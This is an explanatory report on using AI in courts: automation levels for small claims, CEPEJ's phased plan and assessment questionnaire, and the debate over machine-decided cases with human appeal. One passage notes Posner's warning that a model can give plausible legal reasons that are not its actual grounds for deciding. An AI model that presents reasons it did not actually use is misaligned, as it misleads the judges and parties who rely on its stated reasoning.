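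The record should contain at least the tool's output and the person's final decision, so that the court can compare them and see how often people change the tool's answer.

### An unpaid invoice of 1,800 euros

Suppose a builder claims 1,800 euros from a homeowner for retiling a bathroom. The table shows one reasonable way to divide the work, assuming a human judge decides the claim. Some people argue that a machine could decide such claims if the parties could appeal to a human, but the table does not cover that option.

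| Step | What matters most in the rating | The tool's highest level | Who decides and can override | If the tool fails | What the court records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake: which procedure and queue? | Little discretion, but the parties may not notice a wrong queue | Decide for the receipt; act unless stopped for the queue | Clerk | A clerk sorts by hand and the filing date stands | The category and any change to it |
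| Service: did the claim reach the homeowner? | High stakes; a homeowner who never received the claim cannot object | Draft the notice; inform about delivery | Clerk, or the judge in a dispute | No deadline starts | Address and proof of delivery |
| Missing documents: is the claim complete? | A request is easy to correct, a rejection much less so | Recommend a request, never a rejection | Clerk for requests, judge for rejections | A clerk uses a checklist | The request and the reply |
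| Default: may the builder win without a defence? | High stakes, hard to reverse, and some hidden discretion | Inform | Judge | No default judgment until a clerk has checked the post | Deadline calculation and all letters received |
| Defence: what does the homeowner dispute? | An omission is hard to see | Inform, with links to the text | Judge | The judge works from the filings alone | The list of issues and the judge's changes |
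| Evidence: did the builder do the work properly? | Much discretion | Inform by finding documents | Judge | The judge searches the file | The documents searched |
| Judgment: must the homeowner pay, and how much? | High stakes and much discretion | Draft, after the judge has decided | Judge | The judge writes it | The judge's decision, with its time, and the draft |
| Costs: who pays them, and how much? | The arithmetic is easy to check, but the choice of who pays may need judgment | Recommend an amount | Judge, or a clerk under a fixed scale | A clerk uses the scale | The figures and the rule applied |
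| Publication: which details must the court remove? | No effect on the result, but disclosure is irreversible | Recommend removals | Clerk | The court delays publication | The removals and any corrections |

In the missing-documents step, how much authority a tool has matters as much as the task it performs. Bloomberg Law's *AI Can Assist Human Judges, but It Can't Replace Them Yet* reports that courts are experimenting with AI that checks whether filings conform to court rules. If such a tool wrongly asks the builder for a copy of the contract, the builder loses a few minutes, but if it wrongly rejects the claim, the time limit for suing may pass before anyone corrects the mistake.

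Default is one of the most dangerous steps to automate in this case, although it looks like the easiest. Suppose the builder's standard terms charge 5% interest a month on late payments, which adds 90 euros a month to the debt, and the homeowner never replies. The invoice is genuine, the deadline has passed and the arithmetic is correct, so a tool that checked only these things would approve the whole claim. But the homeowner is a consumer, and the interest term may be unfair. In *Banco Español de Crédito* (2012), the EU Court of Justice held that national law may not prevent a court from examining such a term on its own initiative in a payment order procedure, even if the consumer has not objected. Somebody with legal training therefore has to read the terms even when nobody disputes them.

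In the table, the tool may write the judgment only after the judge has recorded a decision. People disagree about whether a judge can separate deciding from writing the reasons, and a stricter court might not let the tool draft the reasons at all.

### How sorting and summarising can change the result

Suppose now that the homeowner does reply, but in a letter rather than on the official defence form. She explains that she told the builder in March that the tiles were coming loose. A sorting tool files the letter as general correspondence. When the deadline passes, the system marks the claim as undefended and adds it to the queue for default judgments. The judge who opens the case finds a claim, proof of delivery and no defence, so she may apply the law correctly and still reach the wrong result.

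The letter could also reach the judge and have no effect. If it is six pages long and mostly about the builder's rudeness, an AI summary might leave out the loose tiles mentioned on page five. The judge would then have no reason to ask the builder about them or order an inspection.

AI scheduling and translation can do similar damage. *Artificial Intelligence in Courts and Dispute Resolution* describes them as procedural uses that seem less controversial but directly affect a person's ability to take part in the case. For example, if an automated calendar leaves a defendant too little time to prepare, the trial may be unfair whatever the judge does at the hearing.

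According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, Canada's rules for administrative software cover any system that makes or supports an administrative decision at any point in the process, even when an officer makes the final decision. The rules do not govern judges, but a court could likewise rate every tool that affects what reaches the judge.

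Someone also has to choose the tool's settings. In *Una cartografía de las actuaciones procesales automatizadas*, a Spanish study of automated procedural acts, Julià-Pijoan (2026) accepts such acts as long as they remain attributable to the court. But he argues that configuring the system is a form of rule-making and must respect the state's power over procedural law. If a technician sets the software to recognise a defence only when it arrives on the official form, that setting creates a procedural requirement that no legislature or judge has approved.

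The public seems to worry least about automation at the early stage of gathering information. In *Algorithms in the court*, Barysė and Sarel (2023) applied the four functions from Parasuraman and colleagues to judging. They asked 296 people online which level of automation would be fairest for each function, on a five-point scale from manual to fully automated. Respondents favoured a middle level for gathering information and lower levels for analysing it, choosing a decision and carrying it out. Legal professionals wanted even less automation than others in carrying out decisions. The survey measured beliefs about fairness, which can help a court anticipate complaints. It does not show where mistakes do the most harm, and an error in gathering information can affect everything that follows.

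Judges often seem to resist advice from software. This is the best evidence against worrying too much about tools that sort and summarise case material, but it is much more reassuring about tools that make recommendations. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviewed research on AI in bail, sentencing and parole, and concluded that decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. If an explicit risk score barely influences judges, a summary might not influence them much either. But a judge can see a score and disagree with it, whereas she cannot object when a summary leaves out a letter she doesn't know exists.

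### The phased plan in the CEPEJ Guidelines

CEPEJ's plan for generative AI starts with simple office work and moves gradually towards the judge's own work:

- In the preparatory phase, the court audits its readiness, trains staff, writes safety protocols and sets up oversight committees.
- Phase one covers basic support, such as copying names, dates and amounts into templates, analysing workload, helping to allocate cases, answering simple procedural questions and transcribing hearings afterwards.
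- Phase two adds hearing minutes, standard documents, routine orders and indexes for long files. Tools may also check whether appeals meet formal requirements, and compare the claim with the response to find the issues in dispute.
- Phase three begins with suggested case law and summaries, continues with outlines of where the parties agree and disagree, and ends with proposed drafts in highly standardised procedures. A human still makes every legal determination and approves every output.

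Only phase three has express conditions for entry. The earlier phases must have gone well, the court must approve each of the three sub-phases separately, and it must have a clear procedure for rolling back the change. The Guidelines also say in general terms that courts should rigorously evaluate accuracy, effectiveness and safety before expanding their use of AI to more sensitive functions, but they do not specify what result would justify moving from phase one to phase two.

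For phase one, CEPEJ suggests measuring workload, user satisfaction and how long people take to adapt. These measures are also rather weak, because a tool that misfiled the homeowner's letter could do well on all three. The clerks would have less post to read, and the homeowner might never learn what went wrong. Phase two adds checks for biased decisions, efficiency tests and an analysis of how people use the tools. A court would be sensible to count sorting errors from the start.

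CEPEJ wants courts to pilot all of this in payment orders, claims for fixed sums, small oral trials, standardised administrative fines and labour claims over uncontroversial amounts, provided all the evidence is documentary. The builder's claim qualifies when he files it but may stop qualifying once the homeowner complains about the tiles, because the judge may then need to hear a witness or an expert. The Guidelines do not cover cases that change in this way. A simple rule would be to remove a case from the pilot as soon as a party disputes a fact that the documents cannot settle.

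Other matters require "full human judicial intervention", with generative AI limited to technical support. These are matters that affect fundamental rights, involve minors or incapacitated people, or could deprive someone of liberty. CEPEJ also excludes generative AI from cases that need a novel interpretation of the law, from the review of laws against a constitution or treaty, and from the assessment of evidence at trial. It advises against relying on generative AI to work out how recent legislation should develop, because the model may not have been trained on the new rules.

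The Guidelines are not entirely consistent about using AI in decisions that affect liberty. The paragraph on excluded matters allows only technical support, but a later one calls for understandable explanations of "AI-generated recommendations affecting liberty" and for systems that promote alternatives to prison. Recommending that a judge release or detain someone goes beyond technical support. A court that writes its own rules should probably follow the stricter paragraph and treat the later one as a safeguard for places that already use such tools.

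### Does complexity track risk?

Simple work is a good place to start because the right answer is usually clearer, so testers can count errors, and because a standard procedure provides many similar cases to learn from. Simple steps also tend to involve less discretion, and on that criterion CEPEJ's order broadly agrees with the ratings in the invoice example.

CEPEJ's phases do not always reflect how much a task can affect a case. CEPEJ puts helping to allocate cases in phase one, among functions that it says do not directly affect judicial decisions, although the choice of judge can affect the outcome. It puts finding the disputed issues in phase two and summaries in phase three. Yet a tool that misses an issue may do as much harm as one that summarises it badly, because the judge may never consider the question.

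Simple cases can also be riskier than complex ones because fewer people examine them. In a dispute between two banks over a complicated loan, each side has lawyers who would probably notice if a summary left out their main argument. In a small claim, the defendant may have no lawyer and the judge may have only ten minutes for the case. Courts also run simple procedures in bulk. If a sorting tool makes a serious mistake in 1% of 20,000 claims a year, it affects 200 people.

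Eviction is the hardest case for the plan. A claim for unpaid rent fits the pilot list well, since the sum is fixed and the lease and bank statements prove it. The amount owed may be no larger than the builder's invoice, and the law may be just as simple. However, the tenant can lose their home over the same arrears. In Spain, for example, a landlord can claim the rent and the tenant's removal in the same proceedings.

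CEPEJ's exclusion for fundamental rights might keep evictions out of the pilots, but this is uncertain. In *McCann v. the United Kingdom* (2008), which concerned a local authority, the European Court of Human Rights held that anyone at risk of losing their home should in principle be able to have an independent tribunal decide whether the eviction is proportionate. In *F.J.M. v. the United Kingdom* (2018), the Court declined to extend this requirement to a private landlord's claim. A court could therefore conclude that the exclusion does not cover private evictions and include them in a pilot. The exclusion for minors might not keep these cases out either, because children living in the home are not usually parties to the case.

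Under the five criteria, a tool could reasonably add up the missed payments and show the judge where each figure comes from, but it should not sort the claim as undefended, recommend an eviction or draft the order before a judge has read the file. The tenant may lose a home, and a successful appeal may come after the landlord has let the home to someone else. A tenant without a lawyer may also struggle to contest a mistake in time.

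## Whether a machine may decide small cases with a human on appeal

The plan for the builder's 1,800-euro claim assumed that a judge would decide it. Some lawyers and judges, including some who have run courts, think a machine could decide such claims, with a judge hearing the case only if the losing party appeals. Legal Cheek reports that the English judiciary's position statement of October 2026 bars AI tools from determining the outcome of a case, which currently rules out such fully automated decisions.

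### What exists so far

CEPEJ has had no reports of courts deciding cases without any human supervision, so the evidence comes from systems that only resemble this arrangement.

Among court procedures, the payment order for undisputed debts comes closest to a machine deciding small cases with a human on appeal. German courts have handled these orders largely by computer since the 1980s. The creditor enters the amount and the reason for the debt, and a program checks the form and produces the order without examining whether the debt exists. The debtor has two weeks to object and need not give reasons. If the debtor objects and either side wants to pursue the claim, a judge decides it, so the program never has to resolve a dispute. A debtor who stays silent gets another chance to object after the court issues an enforcement order.

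The best-known example of a machine that resolves disputes, Estonia's "robot judge", seems never to have existed. Crootof (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In*, repeated news reports from that year that a team was designing an AI system for claims of up to 7,000 euros. The system would analyse the uploaded documents in contract disputes and reach a decision that the parties could appeal to a human judge. Estonia's justice ministry denied the story in 2022, stating that there had been no such project, nor even an ambition for one, and that it was looking for ways to automate procedural steps. The reports describe the arrangement well, but they are not evidence that anyone has tried it.

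Private arbitration has gone further. The American Arbitration Association offers an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that can be decided on documents alone and are worth up to either 25,000 or 50,000 US dollars. Sir Geoffrey Vos, who describes the system in *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary* (2026), was not sure which limit applies. Both parties must agree to use it. The AI evaluates the claims and drafts the award, and a human arbitrator checks the reasoning and the result. In the terms used for the builder's claim, the AI recommends and a person decides, so even in this system human review comes before the decision rather than on appeal.

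### The case for letting a machine decide

Vos, the outgoing head of civil justice in England and Wales, has argued in several speeches that delay in the courts is a reason to let AI decide some cases. In *What a difference a year makes* (2025), he said that nobody could really tell him why AI should not assess personal injury damages from the published cases. He estimated that AI would take a couple of minutes, while the wait for a judge might be two years. He also points out that people already accept some machine decisions. eBay, for example, handles 60 million disputes a year and reportedly resolves 90% of them without human intervention. However, a buyer who loses on eBay can still sue, whereas someone who loses in court can only appeal.

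Lord Briggs, a judge on the UK Supreme Court, found in a 2016 review that people in England and Wales had very poor access to justice for small and moderate claims, because lawyers cost too much relative to the sums at stake. Free chatbots can now draft a passable claim in seconds, so Briggs (2026), in *AI and Civil Justice*, expects a "tsunami" of claims from people without lawyers. Court staff and judges take far longer just to read a claim, and he doubts that taxpayers will pay for many more staff and judges. He also thinks that tools which only assist judges, for example by summarising files, will not save nearly enough time. On this view, the realistic alternative to a machine's decision in a small claim may be a very long wait or no decision at all.

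In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), the American law professor Eugene Volokh gives the fullest theoretical defence of AI judges. He argues that we should evaluate a judge's results and ignore the process that produced them. He proposes a test in which a panel of experts, perhaps retired judges, would read opinions without knowing whether an AI or a human judge wrote them. If the AI's opinions persuaded the panel at least as often as those of the average human judge, the AI would be good enough for the job.

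Volokh would introduce AI judges gradually. An AI would first draft opinions for judges to review. If judges almost never had to revise the drafts and the AI passed the blind test, it could start deciding cases itself. He compares this to a law firm that checks a junior lawyer's every brief until it trusts her judgment, then makes her a partner and stops checking. He suggests trying AI first in arbitration, where the parties can consent, and accepts that replacing American federal judges would require a constitutional amendment. His main worry is that people might hack the program or exploit its glitches.

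This argument has two problems when applied to small claims. First, a low revision rate may only mean that judges have stopped reading the drafts carefully. The blind test helps with this, but not with the second problem, which is that Volokh uses persuasion as the criterion only for questions of law and the application of law to facts. He says that fact-finding needs a different test. Small claims often depend on facts, such as whether the builder laid the tiles badly, and an opinion can be very persuasive while getting those facts wrong.

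### Is there a right to a human decision?

The main objection in principle is that people are entitled to have a human decide their case. Vos holds a version of this view despite his enthusiasm for the technology. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary* (2026), he contrasts a court with a government office that uses AI to set someone's pension. The pensioner can challenge the office's decision in court, but a final court decision is the last chance to assert a right. He would therefore allow machine-made judgments only with the parties' fully informed consent and after a careful public debate and new legislation.

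The objection is weaker if a human judge is available on appeal. In his *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls* at Durham University, Vos (2025) thought people might easily come to accept routine decisions by machines if they could appeal to a human. He also doubted that an AI could be an "independent and impartial tribunal" under the European Convention on Human Rights, although he could see both sides. By August 2026 he was asking whether a final human appeal should remain available in every case.

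Older human rights cases suggest that an appeal may not solve the Convention problem. In *Albert and Le Compte v. Belgium* (1983), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a professional body need not meet all the requirements of a fair trial if a court with full power over the case could review its decision. But in *De Cubber v. Belgium* (1984), it refused to extend this reasoning to an ordinary criminal court, which had to be impartial at first instance too. A state might therefore be more likely to comply with the Convention if it made the machine's decision an administrative step before court proceedings, with a right to a full hearing afterwards. Little would change for the homeowner, except that the judge would hear her case afresh.

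In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, doubts that there should be a general right to a human decision. He observes that no jurisdiction has defined the right precisely. He considers several justifications, including accuracy and people's interest in taking part in the decision and receiving reasons, and finds that none supports a general right. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, he would instead insist on better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

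Huq's position is attractive where someone can measure which decisions are better. A court can check a prediction that a defendant will miss a hearing by seeing whether the defendant turns up. No later event shows whether a judgment about loose tiles was right, so the court would have to pay experts to decide a sample of cases again. Until it does, a right to the better decision gives the homeowner very little to rely on.

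Many official versions of the right to a human decision allow a machine to decide first and a person to review the decision afterwards. *The right to human decision* (2026) lists the European Union, China, Canada and the United States among those that have endorsed such a right, which it describes as a right to have a person with final authority review important AI decisions. CEPEJ is stricter and wants direct access to a human judge guaranteed in every case. An appeal that costs 200 euros or needs the court's permission would probably not meet CEPEJ's standard.

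Consent would avoid much of this difficulty. Vos argues in *AI in Arbitration* that imposing a machine's decision on people in court is quite different from letting them choose to have a machine decide. Two building firms that choose an AI arbitrator have little reason to complain. But a tenant who must choose between a machine today and a judge in two years is under some pressure to accept the machine, and a defendant who never answers the claim has not consented. A strict consent rule would therefore exclude undefended claims, which courts handle in bulk and would most like to automate.

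### How machine judgment might change the law

Another objection is that the law would change to suit the machine. Re and Solow-Niederman (2019), in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, distinguish the ideal of "equitable justice", in which a judge uses some discretion in applying the law to an individual, from that of "codified justice", which applies standard procedures to a set of facts. They argue that AI would push courts towards codified justice because it is efficient and at least appears impartial, and that the public and the legal profession would then come to value discretion less.

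If the homeowner missed the deadline for her defence because she was in hospital, a judge might have discretion to accept it late. A legislature designing rules for a machine might replace that discretion with a fixed extension of 14 days on proof of illness. The fixed rule would be easier to apply and predict, but it would not help someone who missed the deadline because she was caring for a dying parent. After some years, people might see any exception for her as favouritism.

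This worry is more serious for criminal sentencing and appeals, where Re and Solow-Niederman expect the greatest effect, than for small debts. They accept that codified justice is older than AI and, according to a Jotwell review of their article, cite federal sentencing as a precedent. Many people with a small claim would probably prefer a quick and predictable answer to a judge's discretion. Allowing appeals to a human would preserve some discretion, but only for people who appealed.

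Vos and Crootof also worry that the law would stop developing. An AI system reflects the state of knowledge when its developers built it, and Vos fears that people may eventually be unable to check its answers. If judges saw only the few small claims that were appealed, they would have fewer chances to notice that a rule about, say, online purchases no longer made sense.

### Posner and Saran's experiments

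Eric Posner and Shivam Saran, also at the University of Chicago, have compared a language model's decisions with those of real judges. *Judge AI* (2025) repeats an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges, who decided a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The experiment used four versions of the case, varying whether the materials portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Posner and Saran gave these versions to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

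Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. Sympathy influenced the judges, while precedent had little effect on them. Law students in the original experiment decided much as GPT-4o did. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make the model behave more like the judges, with little success.

Their later study, *Silicon Formalism*, used a more ordinary dispute. A driver injures a friend in an accident while giving them a lift, and the court must decide which state's law applies. According to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry*, the study varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the law was a firm rule or a flexible standard. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time. The 61 federal judges it was compared with were inconsistent, and UChicago News reports that they occasionally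 made factual or legal errors. The judges followed the law somewhat more often under the rule than under the standard, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Supporters of AI judges can read these results as a clear success. Sympathy was legally irrelevant in the war crimes case, so a judge who let it affect the outcome treated defendants differently for a reason the law does not recognise. Someone bringing a small claim against a charming opponent might well prefer to have GPT-5 decide it.

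Posner reads the results more sceptically. In a lecture in April 2026, he pointed out that law students also apply rules rigidly, and few people would want them as judges. Judges may respond to sympathy because experience has taught them that applying a rule strictly can produce a bad result, even if they do not say so in their written opinions. A model trained on those opinions learns the stated reasoning but not the considerations that judges leave out. A Washington Post column, republished in part by the University of Chicago Law School, suggested that the war crimes result shows either the judges' fallibility or their wisdom, and that the two may be the same.

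More experiments of this kind cannot settle the disagreement, because it is about what judges are for. Both sides can accept that GPT-5 followed the law and that the judges sometimes did not, but they differ over whether a judge should ever depart from the law out of sympathy. Many people's answer will depend on the case. Departing from precedent to spare a sympathetic war crimes defendant seems hard to defend, while giving a sick homeowner an extra week seems decent.

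The experiments also leave out much of what happens in a small claim, such as working out which of two people is lying about a conversation. Because sympathy was legally irrelevant in the war crimes study, it does not show what a model does when the law requires it to consider hardship. A perfect score also requires questions with one correct answer, and flexible standards often allow more than one.

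*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers*, a 2026 sentencing study, found that every model it tested came closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges themselves did, and concluded that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately. The finding is good evidence of consistency but weaker evidence of accuracy, because a program that always imposed the judges' average sentence would score perfectly even if that average was far too harsh.

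### How many errors an appeal corrects

Supporters often answer these objections by pointing to the right to appeal to a human. How much that right helps depends mostly on how many of the people who wrongly lose use it.

Suppose a machine decides 10,000 small claims a year and gets 2% of them wrong. This produces 200 wrong decisions. If one wronged party in ten appeals, judges see 20 of them. Even if every one of those appeals succeeds, 180 errors stand. In general, the number that remain is

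N × e × (1 − a × s)

where N is the number of decisions, e the error rate, a the share of wronged parties who appeal and s the share of those appeals that succeed. With a at 10%, even perfect appeal judges can correct only a tenth of the errors. Halving the machine's error rate to 1% would leave 90. To reach the same number through appeals alone, 55% of wronged parties would have to appeal.

The one-in-ten figure is an assumption, and the true share will vary between courts, but it is likely to be low in small cases. An appeal over 300 euros may cost more in fees and lost wages than the person could win. Some people will not realise that the decision was wrong, and the machine's written reasons may not help them much to see the error, since Posner warns that a model can produce plausible legal arguments that are not its actual grounds for deciding.

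None of this shows that human judges would do better. If they got 3% of the same claims wrong and people appealed at the same rate, 270 errors would stand. Langford (2020) argues that critics of automated decisions should weigh machine failure against human failure, and this calculation supports his argument. Still, the right to appeal is a poor reason to accept a machine whose accuracy nobody has measured.

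The rate of successful appeals is also a misleading measure of accuracy. In the example, judges overturn 20 of 10,000 decisions, so a court that treated this as the error rate would report 0.2% when the true figure is 2%. Making appeals harder would lower the reported rate even if the machine made just as many errors.

Appeals to a judge also reduce the savings from automation. If 3,000 of the 10,000 losing parties asked for a judge, the court would have to hold 3,000 hearings and would lose much of the benefit. A court under financial pressure therefore has an incentive to keep appeals rare, perhaps by charging a fee or setting a short deadline.

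An appeal from a machine's decision would need to be a complete rehearing. Vos notes that appeal courts do not overturn a decision just because they would have reached a different conclusion on the facts. There is little reason to give a program that read the documents the same deference as a judge who heard the witnesses. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* observes that European data protection law gives no guidance on how to judge the quality of human review after an automated decision, so that law does not settle what kind of appeal is needed.

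Alternatively, a person could briefly check every decision before it takes effect. Nevada planned something like this for disputes over unemployment benefits. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), an AI would recommend a ruling and a human referee would review it, cutting the process from three hours to five minutes. At that speed, checking 10,000 decisions would take about 830 hours, roughly as long as 280 full three-hour reviews. The five-minute check would correct more errors than the appeals in the example if it caught more than one error in ten. That rate is low, but a hurried referee who nearly always agrees with the machine could still fall short of it.

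A program tends to repeat the same mistake, which makes its errors easier to trace than the scattered mistakes of human judges. If it always misreads a certain kind of letter as an admission of the debt, one successful appeal can expose the fault, and the court can search for the other cases it affected. But an ordinary appeal changes the result only for the person who brought it. The other 180 people in the example would benefit only if the rules required the court to find and reopen their cases.

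A court that wants to try automated decisions should therefore probably copy the payment order rather than the appeal. The machine's answer would be a proposal, which either party could reject within a reasonable time, free of charge and without giving reasons. If either did, a judge would decide the case from the beginning, and nobody could enforce the proposal in the meantime. This procedure would still fail people who never opened the letter, so the court would have to confirm delivery and have someone with legal training check undefended claims for problems such as an unfair interest term.

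The amount in dispute should not be the only test of which cases qualify, because tenants can be evicted over small arrears. Briggs guesses that the average taxpayer would let a robot decide a dispute over a second-hand kettle, but would want a human where the case put their liberty, home, access to their children or solvency at risk. He thinks the public should decide which cases need a human, since it pays for the judges. CEPEJ's exclusions for generative AI reflect a broadly similar distinction.

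## Checking a system against the CEPEJ Charter

Once a court has decided how much a tool may do, it has to check whether the product complies with the Charter. The Charter's five principles are too general for this, since almost any supplier can claim that its users remain in control. The Assessment Tool, CEPEJ's questionnaire, turns the principles into questions about a particular system. For example, the right of access to a judge becomes the question of whether the system has a human alternative. If it does, the follow-up questions are whether the user must opt out of the AI to reach it and what the court has done to make this easy. An official can answer by inspecting the software.

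Most of the 29 questions take a yes or no answer, often with further questions and space for an explanation. Some answers bring up the warning "you should reconsider deploying this AI system". This is only advice, so a court can still deploy the system.

### Who completes the questionnaire, and when

CEPEJ wrote the questionnaire for officials who buy software licences for courts and for managers who supervise software development. They should complete it before buying or developing a system, and they can repeat it when they update one. They can also use it earlier, as a list of points to cover in the specification. CEPEJ recommends that they then discuss their answers in a supervisory group. It does not specify the members, but a judge who will use the tool and a clerk who knows the current procedure would be sensible choices.

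A court buying a system often cannot answer questions about its training data or source code. CEPEJ therefore suggests that the court ask suppliers to complete the questionnaire when they respond to a call for tenders. The court can use the answers as a starting point for its own analysis, or hold the supplier accountable for them.

To hold the supplier accountable, the court should state in the tender documents that every bid must include the completed questionnaire and evidence for each answer. The contract should then include the answers as promises, so that the court can end it or claim its money back if one turns out to be false. Otherwise the supplier risks little by giving favourable but false answers. The court should also require a new questionnaire after every major update, because the supplier may replace the underlying language model without visibly changing the product.

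### The questions and their warnings

CEPEJ lists 14 risks and links each one to a principle, nine of them to fundamental rights. It does not link the risks to individual questions, so the table places each risk beside the questions that seem most relevant to it.

| Part of the questionnaire | Questions | Main risks | Answers that bring up the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description and context | 1–4 | Use for a purpose the developers did not intend | Nobody has clearly defined the problem (3) or the context of use (4) |
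| Fundamental rights | 5–12 | Profiling of judges; AI in place of a judge; forced use; unjustified grounds for a judgment; an unfair advantage for one party; disclosure of personal data or trade secrets; a wrong balance between rights | The system makes decisions but cannot give justified legal grounds (9) |
| Non-discrimination | 13 | Discrimination | The cause of a discriminatory bias is unknown, or nobody has acted against the bias (13) |
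| Quality and security | 14–20 | Reuse of a model trained for something else; invented legal provisions | The court cannot justify or avoid unofficial training data (15); nothing prevents changes to court data before training (16); storage and operation are not secure (17) |
| Transparency | 21–24 | Unclear criteria; judges who become less accountable because nobody can explain the tool | Nobody can audit the source code (21) or the training data (22), and this is likely to make a trial unfair |
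| User control | 25–29 | Misleading results; misuse by untrained users | None |

Question 3, on whether the problem is clearly defined, is one of the most useful. CEPEJ found in 2026 that developers of court AI often pursue technology for its own sake, so their products do not always meet a real need. For example, "reducing delay" is too vague an answer until the court knows where its cases are waiting.

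Question 9 depends heavily on how the supplier describes the product. If a system that cannot justify its results is meant to make decisions, the court should reconsider. If it is meant to help judges, the court only has to explain the limitation to them. A supplier will nearly always say its product helps judges, and the answer on the form would stay the same even if judges signed every draft unread.

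The questions on bias give courts an incentive not to audit their systems. A court that audits a system and finds a discriminatory bias it cannot explain gets the warning, while one that never audited the system is only advised to consider an audit. It would be safer to treat a missing audit as a reason to wait.

Question 15 is whether the model was trained only on official or certified data. Any product built on a general language model fails this test, so the court has to explain why it needs the other data. The requirement is reasonable, but its value as a warning depends on how easily the court accepts its own explanation.

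Secret code is a less serious problem in some tools than in others. A court could probably tolerate it in transcription software, since anyone can compare the transcript with the recording. A defendant has no similar way to check a risk score produced by secret code.

None of the questions on user control mentions the warning. Question 26 asks whether the system is likely to produce erroneous or misleading results, and what the court plans to do about it, but not how often this happens. The answer would be "yes" for both a transcriber that gets one word in a hundred wrong and a drafting tool that misstates one case in five, so the court has to measure the error rate separately.

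Question 12 has a similar gap for decisions about detention. It asks whether the system encourages release and alternatives to prison. An official who answers "yes" must describe how the developers calibrated and assessed the system, but a "no" requires no explanation.

### A tool that drafts default judgments

Suppose a court wants to buy a tool that drafts default judgments in claims of up to 5,000 euros. The tool reads the claim, its attachments and the proof of delivery, and has a complete draft ready when the judge opens the file. The supplier built it on another company's language model and trained it further on 30,000 past default judgments. The supplier completed the questionnaire as part of its bid, and the court then checked the answers.

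| Question | The supplier's answer | What the court finds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Is the problem clearly defined? | Yes: a backlog of undefended claims | Claims wait seven weeks for proof of delivery, but only two days for a judge to write the judgment | Warning |
| 4. Is the context of use clearly defined? | Yes: all undefended claims | This includes consumer contracts and rent arrears that may lead to eviction | Warning until the court narrows the use |
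| 8. Is there a human alternative? | Yes: the judge can delete the draft | The draft opens automatically, so the judge must opt out | No warning, but drafts should appear only on request |
| 9. Can the system always give justified legal grounds? | Yes: every draft cites the law | Drafts allow the interest claimed without asking whether the contract term is fair | The true answer is "no", but there is no warning because the tool is meant to help judges |
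| 13. Has anyone audited it for bias? | Yes: the supplier, which found none | The audit covered the training data but not the drafts | No warning, but the court needs an independent audit |
| 15. Did the model learn only from official data? | No: the underlying model also learned from web pages | The supplier argues that fluent writing requires this, which is plausible | No warning if the court accepts the reason |
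| 16–17. Are the data safe from alteration, and is the system secure? | Yes | The supplier has suitable procedures, and the court can run the tool on its own servers | No warning |
| 21. Can auditors inspect the source code? | Yes, in confidence | They can inspect the supplier's code but not the other company's model | Warning if this endangers a fair trial |
| 22. Can auditors inspect the training data? | Yes: all 30,000 judgments | The other company keeps its own training data secret | Warning if this endangers a fair trial |
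| 26. Are errors likely? | Yes: the manual tells judges to check every draft | The supplier gives no error rate | No warning |

The court should reject the tool as offered. It could resolve the warning about context by limiting the tool to claims between businesses. The warning about the problem is harder to resolve, because faster drafting would cut at most two days from a delay of more than seven weeks.

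Whether the secrecy endangers a fair trial depends on how thoroughly the judge examines the claims. If she examined every claim herself, it would matter little that nobody can inspect the underlying model. But in a default case no opponent points out what the draft missed, and the judge may have only a few minutes. The court should therefore assume that both conditional warnings apply and that this supplier cannot remove them.

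The best reason for rejecting the tool comes from question 9, which produced no warning. The tool would approve the builder's interest term of 5% a month. It was also trained on past default judgments, so if judges seldom questioned such terms, its drafts probably won't flag them.

The court could instead invite bids for a simpler tool that checks each claim on the day it arrives and alerts a clerk if proof of delivery is missing. When a claim is ready for the judge, the tool could show the deadline, the delivery certificate and every letter received, with links to the originals. This would address the seven-week wait and leave the legal assessment to the judge.

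For a court that later wants help with drafting, CEPEJ's *Reflections of the AIAB on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), written by its advisory board on AI, outlines a more careful process. The judge first enters the essential points of the decision in a template. The software uses standard prompts, does not produce a draft if the judge skips a step, and checks that the draft matches the judge's points. The board also wants the model and its training data to be fully auditable, so the product in the example would still fail.

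### The 2024 pilot

In 2024, institutions in four countries tried the questionnaire on their own systems, with CEPEJ's help. Quiniou (2025) describes the results in *Report on the First Use of the Self-Assessment Tool for AI Systems*.

Italy assessed GIADA 2, which assigns criminal cases automatically. A service provider built it to the court's specifications and trained it on data taken directly from the court's case management system. Only registered users can update the data, and the system records every action. A multidisciplinary team from the court and outside parties audited the model, the data and the results, and found no bias. In its answers, Italy also stated that the system does not facilitate the profiling of judges.

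Spain assessed a speech-to-text system that its justice ministry had built by adapting two freely available models, Whisper and Pyannote. The data are stored in read-only files on a restricted network. The ministry acknowledged that the system may make mistakes. It explains this to users and gives them recommendations, video tutorials and a detailed guide.

Estonia's system, Salme, transcribes hearings and generates court reports, and a person has to do the work if it fails. Nobody had audited its model, or the outside company's model it was built on, for bias. The official who completed the questionnaire nevertheless said that the system may understand some dialects less well because the training data did not represent them properly. The developers have used richer data to reduce the problem. Even if the system is low-risk in general, such errors could matter a good deal to a witness with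 a strong dialect.

France's Cour de cassation, its highest court for civil and criminal cases, assessed a tool that replaces identifying details in rulings before publication. The court expects to receive three to five million decisions a year once the programme is complete. The tool's developers had audited the source code, the data and the explanation of the model. They found that the tool disguised foreign place names less reliably than French ones, which could reveal the identities of people living abroad.

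Annotators, engineers and judges corrected this bias by changing the model to rely more on the document's structure and less on the form of the address. The court also has a second algorithm that alerts the annotators when the tool's results are less reliable. The correction is probably the pilot's best example of what a bias check should achieve, because the team identified who was at risk, found the cause and fixed it.

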